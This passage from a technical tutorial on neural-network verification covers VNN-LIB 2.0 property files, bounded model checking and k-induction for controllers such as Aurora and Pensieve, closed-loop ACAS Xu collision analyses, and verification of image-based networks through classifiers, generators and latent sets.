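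Another benchmark uses networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its designers attached a second part to the networks that uses quadratic and trigonometric functions to calculate how badly a prediction violates the physical constraints. They did this, again, because of the format, which has no sine or cosine.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to the related practice of merging several networks into one file so that a verifier can treat them as one, because the merged file is not the one that runs in the deployed system. Adding layers to a network raises the same problem, and a mistake in those layers changes what the verifier checks without any warning. A quick test is to run the original and extended networks on the same realistic inputs, since their shared outputs should agree up to any approximation error.

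### What the file formats can state

Verifiers take queries from a file or through a programming interface. Demarchi and colleagues describe the early version of VNN-LIB, the format used in the annual competition. It combines two existing standards. The network is a file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models, and the property is a list of formulas in SMT-LIB, a language for logic solvers. Input and output variables appear in the same formulas, so P and Q share one file.

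Under the competition's rules, P and Q may each consist of groups of constraints joined by "and", with "or" between the groups, so one query can cover several boxes. The file must describe a counterexample, whereas the cruise-control example of Demarchi and colleagues states the wanted range of accelerations. If someone submitted that example unchanged, an input that produced an acceptable acceleration would count as a violation.

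It is unclear whether the early format, version 1.0, could express relations such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −1. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the features it lacked, but Roy and colleagues report that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. A likely explanation is that version 1.0 borrowed its operators from SMT-LIB but never defined its own syntax. Every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted different expressions. The format may therefore have allowed linear relations that some tools rejected.

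Version 2.0 removes this uncertainty. Daggitt announced it in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and Roy and colleagues published its foundations the following year. The foundations define which formulas are legal, what type of number each variable holds, and exactly what mathematical problem a file represents. Roy and colleagues also formalised these definitions in Agda, a proof assistant that checks them for consistency.

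A file now declares its networks, with their inputs and outputs, before it lists any constraints. The grammar permits "and", "or", six comparisons (including strict inequality and "not equal"), addition, subtraction and multiplication. Multiplication applies to any two expressions, so the relation that Kazak and colleagues could not state now takes one line. With throughput as `X[0]` and download time as `X[1]`, the example reads, apart from a first line with the version number:

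```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 1.0) (<= X[1] 4.0)))
(assert (== (* X[0] X[1]) 8.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 9.0))
```

Computers run networks with rounded numbers, but many verifiers calculate as if numbers were exact, so a proof can be wrong for the program that runs. In a file with ordinary types such as `float32`, the query is about the rounded calculation. A user who writes `real` instead allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that risk.

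Exact equalities are awkward in either case. If the download time is 3 seconds, the throughput must be 8/3, which has no finite binary representation, so a checker with no error tolerance could reject a valid counterexample. Requiring the product of download time and throughput to lie between 7.99 and 8.01 is safer. Custard's reward could need a similar margin.

The grammar leaves out some relations, but there are ways around most of the gaps:

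| Relation | How to write it in VNN-LIB 2.0 | What the verifier has to handle |
|---|---|---|
| equalities and inequalities between weighted sums | directly | linear constraints |
| "A or B" | directly | several cases |
| "if A, then B" | as "not A, or B", with the comparison in A reversed | several cases, often with a strict inequality |
| one of several values | as equalities joined by "or" | one case per value |
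| product | directly | multiplication of two unknowns |
| quotient, r = s/d | as r·d = s | multiplication of two unknowns |
| sine, logarithm | not available, so it must go into the network | a non-linear layer |

The format has whole-number types, but they rarely help. A declared type must match the type the network accepts, and it applies to all the numbers in one input list. Pensieve's count of remaining chunks is a whole number, but if the network takes it as a decimal, the query must declare it as a decimal too.

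### What verifiers can solve

The standard is designed for verifiers that support only parts of its language, so a verifier may not be able to answer a query even if the file is valid. Daggitt's announcement mentions named sublanguages and a standard command for reporting a verifier's capabilities. Roy and colleagues give non-linear arithmetic as an example of a feature that a verifier may not support. They see partial support as a way for developers to adopt the format without first extending their algorithms.

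Adoption has been quick, judging by the 2026 competition, where all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions of the format. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could read most of the new files and used the old ones when a new file contained something they didn't recognise. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year. VNN-LIB provides a Python package that makes the change easier. It reads a file, checks its types, and can rewrite nested "and" and "or" conditions as a plain list of cases or convert the property to the format used in earlier competitions.

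Files that exist only in version 2.0 are a harder test, because there is no earlier version to use instead. The competition had four such benchmarks, all in its extended track, which was the smaller track and had six benchmarks in total. One of the four, with 50 instances, concerns a cruise control and has "non-linear" in its name. Ladner and colleagues don't describe it, but it presumably contains products of variables.

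Judging by the total scores, at least two tools could handle the cruise control benchmark. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points. α,β-CROWN scored 600, the maximum for six benchmarks, so it was the best or joint best on every one. Vibecheck scored 574, so it earned at least 74 points on the cruise control benchmark even if it got full marks on the other five. PyRAT came third with 478, which it could have reached without solving any cruise control instances, although its developers say that they extended it to handle complex relations between inputs. CORA entered two of the benchmarks that exist only in version 2.0, but not the cruise control one.

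These scores combine proofs and counterexamples, which differ greatly in difficulty. To find a counterexample, a tool can choose a download time, compute the throughput and run the network. To prove that none exists, it has to enclose the curve, much as we did by hand, and refine the enclosure until the bad outputs are unreachable. This can take very long if the requirement holds by only a small margin.

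Multiplication inside the network is more widely supported, and it can replace multiplication in the property. A layer that squares numbers is enough, because

r·d = ((r + d)² − (r − d)²) / 4

Nine of the 13 tools entered the power-grid benchmark, whose networks contain quadratic functions, but they did not necessarily solve it. One of the nine, SobolBox, only samples inputs, so its UNSAT answers are not proofs. Bright, one of the four tools that did not enter, currently supports only ReLU activations.

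Marabou 2.0, which Wu and colleagues presented after the Pensieve study, in 2024, accepts linear constraints joined by "or" and automatically chooses when to split them, so an analyst need not write a separate query for every case. It also has a constraint for the product of two variables, so one could now give it Pensieve's relation directly. But no finite set of linear cases reproduces a product exactly, so the guarantee of an answer that holds for ReLUs and linear constraints does not extend to products.

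### Writing properties in real-world units

A user writing a VNN-LIB file for ACAS Xu has to enter the distance of 55,947.691 feet as 0.6 and negate the requirement. The Vehicle language, which Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues presented in 2025, automates these steps with a compiler. The user defines the conversion from feet to the network's scale once, as a function, and then writes the requirement in feet and radians without negating it: for every valid input, if the intruder is far away and slow, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. Vehicle inserts the conversion, negates the requirement, splits it into cases and passes the resulting queries to a verifier such as Marabou. When the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into the original units.

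This removes several of the errors in the earlier examples, such as an unconverted number or a Q with its inequality reversed, but it doesn't extend what the verifier can solve. The conversion for ACAS Xu only subtracts and divides by constants, so linear requirements in feet remain linear on the network's scale. If a requirement multiplies two unknown inputs, Vehicle's compiler rejects it when the target is a linear query, and the author has to write an enclosure such as 8 − 2d ≤ r ≤ 10 − 2d instead. Vehicle can't check whether that enclosure contains every realistic input, so a wrong constant could still lead to a proof that omits some of them.

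## How are properties written that involve several calls of the network?

Kazak and colleagues could check the congestion controller Custard for a stuck state with a single call of the network, because the history in that state never changes. But a controller can also get stuck raising and lowering its rate forever, even if each decision looks reasonable for the history that led to it. Constraints on one input and one output can't describe this cycle. They also can't describe "the system never reaches this state", because that property depends on where the system starts and how each decision changes the next input.

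With x₁ fixed at 1, the toy network's output is 1 for x₂ from −2 to −1, falls to 0 at −0.75, stays there until −0.5, and then falls to −6 at x₂ = 0. Suppose each output also affects the next input. x₂ starts at −2, and after each call it rises by at most 0.5 if the output was positive and falls by at most 0.5 otherwise. Can the output ever be −3 or lower?

A single-call query over the whole range from −2 to 0 is SAT, with x₂ = 0 as a counterexample. However, an output of −3 requires x₂ to be at least −0.25. Since x₂ rises only from values below −0.75, and by at most 0.5, it never reaches −0.25.

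### Copies of the network side by side

Eliyahu and colleagues use bounded model checking to turn such questions into ordinary verification queries. They treat each input to the network as a state s of the system. The user describes the initial states with a condition I(s), and the transition relation T(s, s′) defines which state s′ can follow state s. Their tool, whiRL, then places k copies of the network side by side to form one large network whose inputs are k successive states.

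P now requires the first state to satisfy I and each later state to follow from the one before it according to T. Q requires at least one of the k states to be bad. The next state usually depends on the network's decision, so T refers to the outputs of earlier copies and P no longer constrains inputs alone. Marabou, the verifier that whiRL uses, allows P to include such constraints.

Suppose the output in the toy system should always stay above −1, which requires x₂ to stay below about −0.417. After three steps, x₂ is at most −0.5, so the query is UNSAT for up to four copies. With five copies it is SAT, because x₂ can take the values −2, −1.6, −1.2, −0.8 and −0.3 in turn, and the output at −0.3 is −2.4. An UNSAT answer for k copies therefore doesn't rule out a violation at call k + 1.

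Large values of k require a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of cases grows from 2ⁿ for one copy with n ReLUs to 2ᵏⁿ for k copies. Eight copies of Aurora, with 48 neurons each, have as many neurons as one copy of Pensieve. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest starting with a small k and increasing it as time permits.

It is also easy to connect the copies wrongly. In Eliyahu and colleagues' three-copy example, x₁ and x₂ are the inputs of the first copy, and x₃ and x₄ are those of the second. The printed constraint ties x₁ to x₂, when it should tie x₁ to x₃. A verifier would accept this constraint but check a different property. Running the example wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it tests whether the output can reach 10, and no input in the permitted range produces more than 8.

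### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If B(s) means that s is a bad state, with the network's output on s taken into account, the query for k calls is

I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". SAT means that some run reaches a bad state within k calls.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as Aurora speeding up if conditions stay excellent. No finite run can violate "eventually", since the good event might come one call later. A loop can, because a system that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same steps forever. If G(s) means that s is good and ¬ means "not", the query is

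I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ) ∧ (sₖ = s₁ ∨ … ∨ sₖ = sₖ₋₁)

The last bracket requires the run to return to a state it has already visited. The search therefore misses infinite runs that never repeat a state, which can exist when inputs are real numbers.

Loops are impossible in Pensieve, because one of its inputs counts the chunks left in the video and falls by one after every download. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore also define bounded liveness, which drops the loop and requires a good state before a deadline:

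I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(sₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ)

The user chooses l. The query is SAT if the states from sₗ to sₖ can all be not good, whether or not any state before sₗ is good.

### Which input can follow which

Many controllers receive a sliding window of recent measurements. Each call drops the oldest measurement and adds a new one, so Aurora's second history must repeat nine of the ten measurements in its first. Without this constraint, the verifier could consider impossible sequences, such as a history of heavy loss followed immediately by one with no loss in any of its ten steps.

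The constraint also makes the query smaller. Aurora receives three statistics per measurement, so eight unconnected copies would have 240 independent inputs. With the sliding window, the eight histories contain only 17 different measurements, or 51 numbers. A loop reduces this further. If two states alternate, the history must be a, b, a, b and so on, so two measurements determine all of it.

The newest measurement is harder to constrain because it depends on the environment. A link may lose packets because this sender is too fast or because someone else has started a download. For this measurement, Eliyahu and colleagues use the over-approximation mentioned earlier. They make T overly permissive, so a counterexample may contain a step that can't occur.

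For example, a permissive T for the toy system might let x₂ move by up to 0.5 in either direction, whatever the output was. Five calls could then take x₂ through −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0, where the output is −6. The last step is impossible in the toy system itself, because the output at −0.5 is 0 and x₂ can then only fall or stay the same.

A relation that is too strict is worse, because it can hide real failures. If T required x₂ to always move by exactly 0.5, the system would go from −2 to −0.5 and then back to −1. The verifier would miss the real path to −0.3, and every query for an output of −1 or below would return UNSAT.

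In Aurora's relation, the network's output determines the sending rate in the newest entry. But the 30 inputs contain ratios and gradients, not rates, so the relation seems to leave the new measurement almost unconstrained. This matters little for the two liveness properties below, because a sender that never slows down can plausibly keep losing packets, and one that keeps slowing down on a quiet link will keep measuring excellent conditions.

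### From bounded search to proof

Bounded search can't prove that a bad state is unreachable, since the next call might reach it. Amir and colleagues added a method called k-induction to whiRL 2.0 to close this gap. For a safety property, it combines two queries:

1. Starting from an initial state, can any of the first k states be bad?
2. Starting from any state at all, can k states that are not bad be followed by a bad one?

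If both queries are UNSAT, no bad state is reachable. The first bad state in a run would have to be among the first k states, which the first query rules out, or come after k states that are not bad, which the second query rules out.

In the toy system, k = 1 is enough to prove that the output stays above −3. The initial state, x₂ = −2, isn't bad. Any state that isn't bad has x₂ below −0.25, and we have already seen that no step from such a state reaches −0.25. Two single-step queries therefore prove the property for runs of any length.

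If the second query is SAT, the result is inconclusive, because the run may start in a state that the system never reaches. Increasing k often helps, but not if unreachable states form a loop of safe states with an exit to a bad state. A run can then go round the loop any number of times before leaving it, so the query is SAT for every k.

The remedy is an invariant, a condition that holds in every initial state and continues to hold after every transition. In the toy system, "x₂ is below −0.25" is an invariant. If no bad state satisfies the invariant, the property holds, and checking this involves only one transition at a time. Finding a useful invariant is difficult, and Amir and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable in general. Some researchers train a second network to act as the invariant, as in the 2026 paper on neural Hamilton-Jacobi safety certificates mentioned earlier.

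For a liveness property, the induction query looks for k successive states that are not good, starting anywhere:

T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ)

If this query is UNSAT, every run contains a good state at least once in every k calls. The proof also covers infinite runs without a loop. For Aurora, every state counts as initial, because a congestion controller must handle whatever conditions it meets. The query then differs from the earlier liveness query only in having no loop condition.

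whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. It searches for a violation with k copies, tries induction with k copies, and increases k by one if neither succeeds. Researchers have since used k-induction outside networking too. Mandal, Amir and colleagues, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, make it part of a design-for-verification approach.

### Results for Aurora and Pensieve

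The ranges for Aurora are those given earlier for excellent conditions and for heavy loss with short queues. The Pensieve queries start after the first chunk, which the player downloads at the second-lowest quality, and cover the rest of the video.

| Requirement | Bounded search | Time for the search | k-induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, excellent conditions: does not keep its rate forever | no violation up to k = 10 | seconds | not reported |
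| Aurora, excellent conditions: eventually speeds up | violated at k = 2 | seconds | proved at k = 2 in seconds |
| Aurora, heavy loss: eventually slows down | no violation up to k = 8 | seconds up to k = 3, hours at k = 7 and 8 | proved at k = 5 in about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve, fast downloads: does not stay at the lowest quality | violated for every k from 2 to 8 | seconds to about an hour | not reported |
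| Pensieve, slow downloads: does not stay at higher qualities | no violation for k from 2 to 8 | seconds to about an hour | a weaker version proved at k = 1 in about 20 minutes |

The heavy-loss property shows the value of induction most clearly. Eliyahu and colleagues stopped the queries for k = 9 and k = 10 after 24 hours, and even an UNSAT answer would have left k = 11 unresolved. The induction proof at k = 5 covers runs of any length. It also shows that Aurora lowers its rate after at least one of any five successive histories with heavy loss, which together span 14 measurements. The rate may still rise overall, because the proof allows four increases for every decrease.

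In the Pensieve violation at k = 8, every chunk of a 36-second video after the first arrives at the lowest quality. Eliyahu and colleagues say the inputs showed that Pensieve could have chosen better. The property alone doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires each chunk to arrive in under four seconds. A chunk of nominal size at the lowest quality arrives in time at any speed above 0.3 megabits per second, and on a connection only slightly faster than that, the lowest quality may well be the right choice.

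They suspect that Pensieve passes the slow-download test and fails the other because of its reward, which penalises frozen playback heavily and so trains the network to be cautious. They also used these properties as an acceptance test, checking Aurora after each of seven training episodes. The properties that the final network satisfied already held after the first episode. The others never held, so more training of the same kind would probably not have fixed them.

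Amir and colleagues' proof for Pensieve covers less than the table's short description might suggest. They fix the buffer at four seconds and set all eight download times to the same value, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1, which gives 111 values. The proof leaves out values between these steps and all histories with unequal download times. Its output condition is also weaker than that of Eliyahu and colleagues, who count any choice above the lowest quality as bad, because it only requires that Pensieve not pick the highest. Since k = 1, the proof consists of ordinary single-call queries.

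### Two papers that disagree about Aurora

Eliyahu and colleagues report that Aurora may never speed up in excellent conditions. In their counterexample, it keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Amir and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, report a proof that it does eventually speed up. They say they proved the property as the earlier paper formulated it. They also say the first version of whiRL couldn't verify this property, although the earlier paper lists it as violated.

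The two results can't both be true of the same network with the same ranges. In a violating loop, every history shows excellent conditions and every output is zero or less. Any two successive states in that loop satisfy the induction query for k = 2, so the query would be SAT.

Different ranges could explain this. Eliyahu and colleagues allow the latency gradient and latency ratio to deviate by up to 0.01, while Amir and colleagues write ε in their appendix without giving its value. An ε below 0.01 would allow fewer histories and could exclude the violation.

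However, another earlier result makes this less likely. The printed liveness formula requires s₂ = s₁ for a loop at k = 2, and a history that stays the same when the window shifts must consist of ten identical measurements. Eliyahu and colleagues also found that Aurora never keeps its rate forever, so its output is never exactly zero on these steady histories. By the same argument as for Custard, the output must have the same sign on all of them. The violation means that the output is negative on all of them, including the ideal history, where the gradient is 0 and both ratios are 1. Every choice of ε includes that history, so changing ε could not produce a proof.

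This argument depends on how the researchers counted k. They also describe loops that alternate between two measurements. If they counted those as k = 2, the violation might be an alternating history that a smaller ε excludes.

Any realistic transition relation T has to permit the loop, because slowing down on a quiet link does not change the measurements. A stricter T is therefore not a convincing explanation either.

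The most likely explanation is that the networks differ. Both papers used ReLU networks with 48 neurons in place of Aurora's original network. Amir and colleagues specify a single hidden layer, while Eliyahu and colleagues don't say how the neurons are arranged. Amir and colleagues also found that networks with similar rewards can behave differently. In the earlier paper, the violation persisted through all seven training episodes, but these belong to one run, and another run could have produced a network that speeds up.

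Running the later paper's network on the ideal history would narrow this down. If the output is zero or less, the proof is wrong, because that history can repeat forever. *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021) provides the code and the original experiments, so anyone can run this test. Until someone does, "Aurora eventually speeds up" is a claim about one trained network, not about Aurora's design.

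### ACAS Xu with aircraft that move

Single-call properties for ACAS Xu require sensible advice in a given encounter. Property 3, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. A network that satisfies this property could still advise a turn too late to avoid a collision, or reverse its advice on the next call.

Checking for collisions requires a model of how the aircraft move. The analysis is closed-loop because each piece of advice changes the flight path, which changes the network's next input. Positions depend on sines and cosines of the heading, so the linear constraints that whiRL uses for T can't describe them exactly. The two studies below instead compute sets of possible positions one second at a time.

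Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, start their analysis when the ownship's sensors first detect an intruder, 8,000 feet away. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder flies straight, and a collision is defined as the two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart.

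They divided the circle of starting positions into 629 arcs and the intruder's headings into 316 intervals, which gives 198,764 small sets of starting states. One large box wouldn't work, because a box that contains the whole circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft have already collided. For each small set, the analysis repeats these steps:

1. Enclose all positions that the aircraft can reach during the next second.
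2. Compute bounds on the network's five scores for the positions at the start of that second.
3. Keep every advisory that could have the lowest score, and follow each one separately from the next second on.
4. If there are more than five cases, merge the closest ones that share an advisory.

When a set failed, they split it into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to twice. After about 12 days, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, and the other 9.7% are undecided. Each step slightly overestimates the set of possible positions, so the computed set may include a collision that no real flight reaches. The share proved safe was only about 75% for intruders approaching from the left or right.

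The choice of starting states also affects the 90.3%. Clavière and colleagues include every heading that points into the circle. This would be correct if the circle stood still, but it moves with the ownship at 700 feet per second. An intruder within about 31 degrees of directly behind the ownship is too slow to enter the circle, whatever its heading. These positions make up about a sixth of the circle and are presumably easy to prove safe. The analysis also omits an intruder straight ahead that flies in the same direction as the ownship, because its heading points out of the circle, even though it enters the circle when the ownship catches up with it.

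Bak and Tran work backward from collisions and allow all legal speeds. They round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them, so one run of the network gives the advice for a whole grid cell. They start from 1,267,200 sets that together cover every possible collision. For each set, they compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and keep only the cells in which the network gives the advice that leads to that set. They repeat this until no cells remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't active yet. In the second case, they have found a path from a safe distance to a collision.

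The aim was to prove the system safe, but the analysis found collisions, usually in less than a minute. The original networks also let the aircraft collide when the encounters were replayed without rounding. The collisions occurred even though the study assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight and an ownship that follows all advice immediately.

Many of the collisions involve a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In one, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. In another, the ownship is already leaving the intruder's path when the system turns it back. A third seems to result from the way the inputs encode direction. When the intruder's direction θ passes from −π to π, a tiny change in its actual direction causes the largest possible jump in the input. The advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong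 right turn, and the aircraft collide a few seconds later.

Random testing would rarely find such cases. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million. They found an average of 17 collisions per batch with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about one collision in every 14 batches when the aircraft started at different altitudes.

Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes. But the proof only checks for collisions once per second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

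The two studies don't contradict each other. Clavière and colleagues fix the speeds so that the ownship is faster, while most of the collisions that Bak and Tran found at the same altitude involve a much slower ownship.

### Comparing two inputs

Copies of a network are also useful when neither input follows from the other. Some requirements, such as "if losses are heavier, Aurora should not send faster", compare the network's outputs on two inputs. A single-call query can't express them because it evaluates the network on only one input. With two copies, P relates the two inputs, s and s′, and Q relates the two outputs.

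For the Aurora requirement, P states that each sending ratio in s′ is at least as high as the corresponding one in s and that all other inputs are equal. Q states that the output for s′ is higher. The query has 96 ReLUs, as many as for two successive calls. It doesn't need the ad hoc threshold of 2 for "heavy" loss. But a network that speeds up by the same amount in all conditions also passes, so the query can't replace the requirement to slow down.

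With x₁ = 1, we can check by hand that the toy network's output never rises as x₂ increases, so a query for two values x₂ ≤ x₂′ with a higher output at x₂′ is UNSAT. A query for two inputs at most 0.1 apart whose outputs differ by more than 1 is SAT, because the output is −4.8 at x₂ = −0.1 and −6 at x₂ = 0. This second query checks robustness for all inputs in the range at once, not just around one data point.

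Two-copy queries are hard for methods that bound each copy separately. In the toy example, the output of each copy lies between −6 and 1, so bounding them separately gives a range of −7 to 7 for the difference. This method can't give a narrower range even if P requires the two inputs to be equal, which makes the difference 0. A verifier can get tighter bounds by tracking the difference between matching units in the two copies, layer by layer.

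Symmetry is another comparison for ACAS Xu. If we mirror an encounter, θ and ψ change sign, and a strong left turn should become a strong right turn. Clavière and colleagues found roughly the same results on both sides and took this as a reason for trust. A two-copy query could test the advice directly by looking for an encounter in which one copy advises a strong left turn and the other, given the mirror image, doesn't advise a strong right turn.

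If the previous advisory was a turn, the mirrored encounter uses a different network, so the query has to include both networks. VNN-LIB 2.0 permits this because a file can declare more than one network. An exact test would probably fail wherever two advisories have almost equal scores, since training doesn't make the networks perfectly symmetric. A more useful Q would treat a mismatched answer in the second copy as a violation only if the strong left turn wins by a clear margin in the first.

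## What if the situation cannot be stated in terms of the inputs?

So far, every property has constrained inputs that a person can name, such as a distance or a download time. A network that steers from camera images receives only brightness values, and no manageable list of ranges on pixels can express "the road bends to the right". Leaving every pixel unconstrained doesn't work either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that the verifier then always returns counterexamples unlike anything a camera would record, such as images without texture.

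Researchers have therefore used trained models to describe the set of inputs. The common objection is that the proof then covers the set the model describes, which may differ from the realistic one.

### A classifier on an inner layer

Cheng and colleagues examined an Audi network that reads a camera image and computes the next waypoint and orientation for a car. One requirement was that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They set up the query as follows:

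1. People label training images by whether the road bends to the right.
2. A second, smaller network learns to predict these labels. Its inputs are the values of the neurons in a layer near the Audi network's output, not the pixels.
3. The verifier looks for values of that layer for which the classifier answers "yes" and the rest of the Audi network produces the forbidden output.

The verifier can ignore the earlier layers, which make up most of the network, because if no permitted values in the chosen layer lead to a violation, no image that produces permitted values does either.

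The layer's values still need limits, since many combinations may correspond to no image. Cheng and colleagues took the limits from the training data. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 across the training images, they allowed that range in the query. These ranges again form a box, this time on neurons, and it was often too loose. In some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons, which adds linear constraints.

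They proved the requirement about steering far left using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends to the right, and they suspect that the network itself is the main reason. A counterexample would be hard to check because it would consist of neuron values, and there may be no image that produces them.

The classifier could not reliably recognise some situations. For traffic in the adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that a network that reduces an image to a few numbers discards whatever it doesn't need for its output, so the late layers may no longer contain information about this traffic. If so, the Audi network's suggestions hardly depend on whether there is a car in the next lane. Attaching the classifier to an earlier layer might recover the information,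 but the verifier would then have more layers to analyse.

### What the classifier's mistakes do to the proof

The proof assumes that the layer's values stay within their recorded limits and that the classifier recognises every right-hand bend. A monitor in the car can check the first assumption and raise a warning whenever a value leaves its range, but it can't check the second. If the classifier misses a bend while all the neurons' values are within their recorded limits, the proof doesn't cover the image and the monitor gives no warning.

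Cheng and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee for this case. They claim that the requirement holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image belongs to the situation but the classifier labels it as outside. The guarantee requires the network to behave safely on all the data used to train the classifier.

This number can be misleadingly high, because γ is a share of all images, not just those with bends. Suppose 2% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses a quarter of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, although the proof omits one bend in four. A classifier that always answers "no" would still give 98%, even though the proof would cover no images. The share of actual bends that the classifier recognises is more informative.

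The opposite mistake does less harm, because a classifier that also accepts some straight roads merely makes the described set an over-approximation.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related method in which the classifier takes the image itself as input. To check that a car brakes at stop signs, one trains a separate network to recognise stop signs, then has a verifier search for an image that this network classifies as a stop sign but for which the car's network doesn't brake. A counterexample is now an image that people can look at. However, the verifier has to search over all pixel values and account for both networks, and it may find a meaningless pattern that the recogniser misclassifies as a stop sign.

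### A generator in front of the network

A model can also produce the right images instead of recognising them. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. The shrunken camera image has 8 × 16 = 128 pixels, but the requirements concern the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the runway.

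They trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, along with two latent variables, extra inputs with no preset meaning that account for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. A box on those four inputs describes a set of runway images, and the generator supplies the correlations between pixels.

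The training data consisted of 10,000 flight-simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Most verifiers can't handle the best generator's type of architecture, so the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network to imitate it. They then divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the possible steering commands in each, and followed the aircraft from cell to cell.

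They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft comes close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing away from the centre.

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. To measure how much this leaves out, Katz, Corso and colleagues took each training image and used a verification tool to find the closest image that the generator can produce for the same position and heading. Their recall metric is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of their closest generated image. The metric revealed that one candidate generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the centre-line dashes.

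Recall measures how close the generated images come to real ones, but the proof does not cover a real image that is merely close to a generated one. The error variable used earlier for approximate division would fix this. If every real image differs from some generated image by at most δ per pixel, adding an error between −δ and δ to each pixel expands the described set to include every real image. But this adds 128 inputs, and δ would come from a sample of images. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave the combination of generated images and noise to future work, along with other weather and times of day.

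*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still called this approach the state of the art for image-based controllers and noted that no established method can mathematically describe the range of images a real system may receive.

### Choosing the set in a latent space

A better generator usually makes the query harder, because the verifier has to analyse the generator together with the network. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) point out in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* that if the generator can't draw some variation, such as a turned head, the verifier never tests it, and the proof may wrongly suggest that the network handles it.

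Their method keeps the generative model but leaves its image-drawing part out of the verification query. They split a classifier into early layers that extract features from the image and late layers that choose the class. After the early layers, they attach an encoder that converts the features into latent variables. They train a decoder to reconstruct the image from these variables, which forces the variables to capture what the image shows. The encoder is invertible, so a set of latent values can be converted back into a set of features and passed through the late layers. The verifier analyses only this path from latent values to class.

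Hanspal and Lomuscio choose the latent set in three ways:

- **Segment:** the values between the encodings of two images, for example of the same object in two poses.
- **Axis:** a range for one latent variable that they trained to represent a particular change, such as rotation.
- **Region:** a small box around the encoding of one image, in which all latent variables may change.

They compared the methods on a network that classifies faces by gender. Each pipeline received the same 100 segment queries about a "head flip", presumably a face turned the other way:

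| Description | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small image generator in front | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| large image generator in front | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| latent set, 32 variables | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| latent set, 192 variables | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s |

The large generator produced the most realistic faces, but the verifier couldn't complete any proofs with it. The latent sets made the queries fast. On larger networks that recognise traffic signs or rendered objects, the method proved 92 to 96 of 100 queries.

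The last two rows use the same classifier and the same pairs of images, but there are 99 proofs with one learned description and 88 with the other. At least 11 verdicts therefore depend on the choice of description. Region queries, in which everything may vary at once, were much harder. With 32 latent variables, fewer than 10% of them succeeded, and only for very small boxes.

Counterexamples need checking too, because the decoder doesn't exactly reverse the encoder. After the decoder had turned the counterexamples into images, the classifier still misclassified 34% of them on the face dataset, 85% on traffic signs and 70% on clothing. A short search starting from each failed counterexample raised these shares to 100%, 92% and 96%.

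One might object that the network's own early layers help define the set on which it is tested. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that these layers and the encoder together act like any other encoder. If the early layers give two images the same features, the late layers must give them the same class, so treating the images as one hides no failure.

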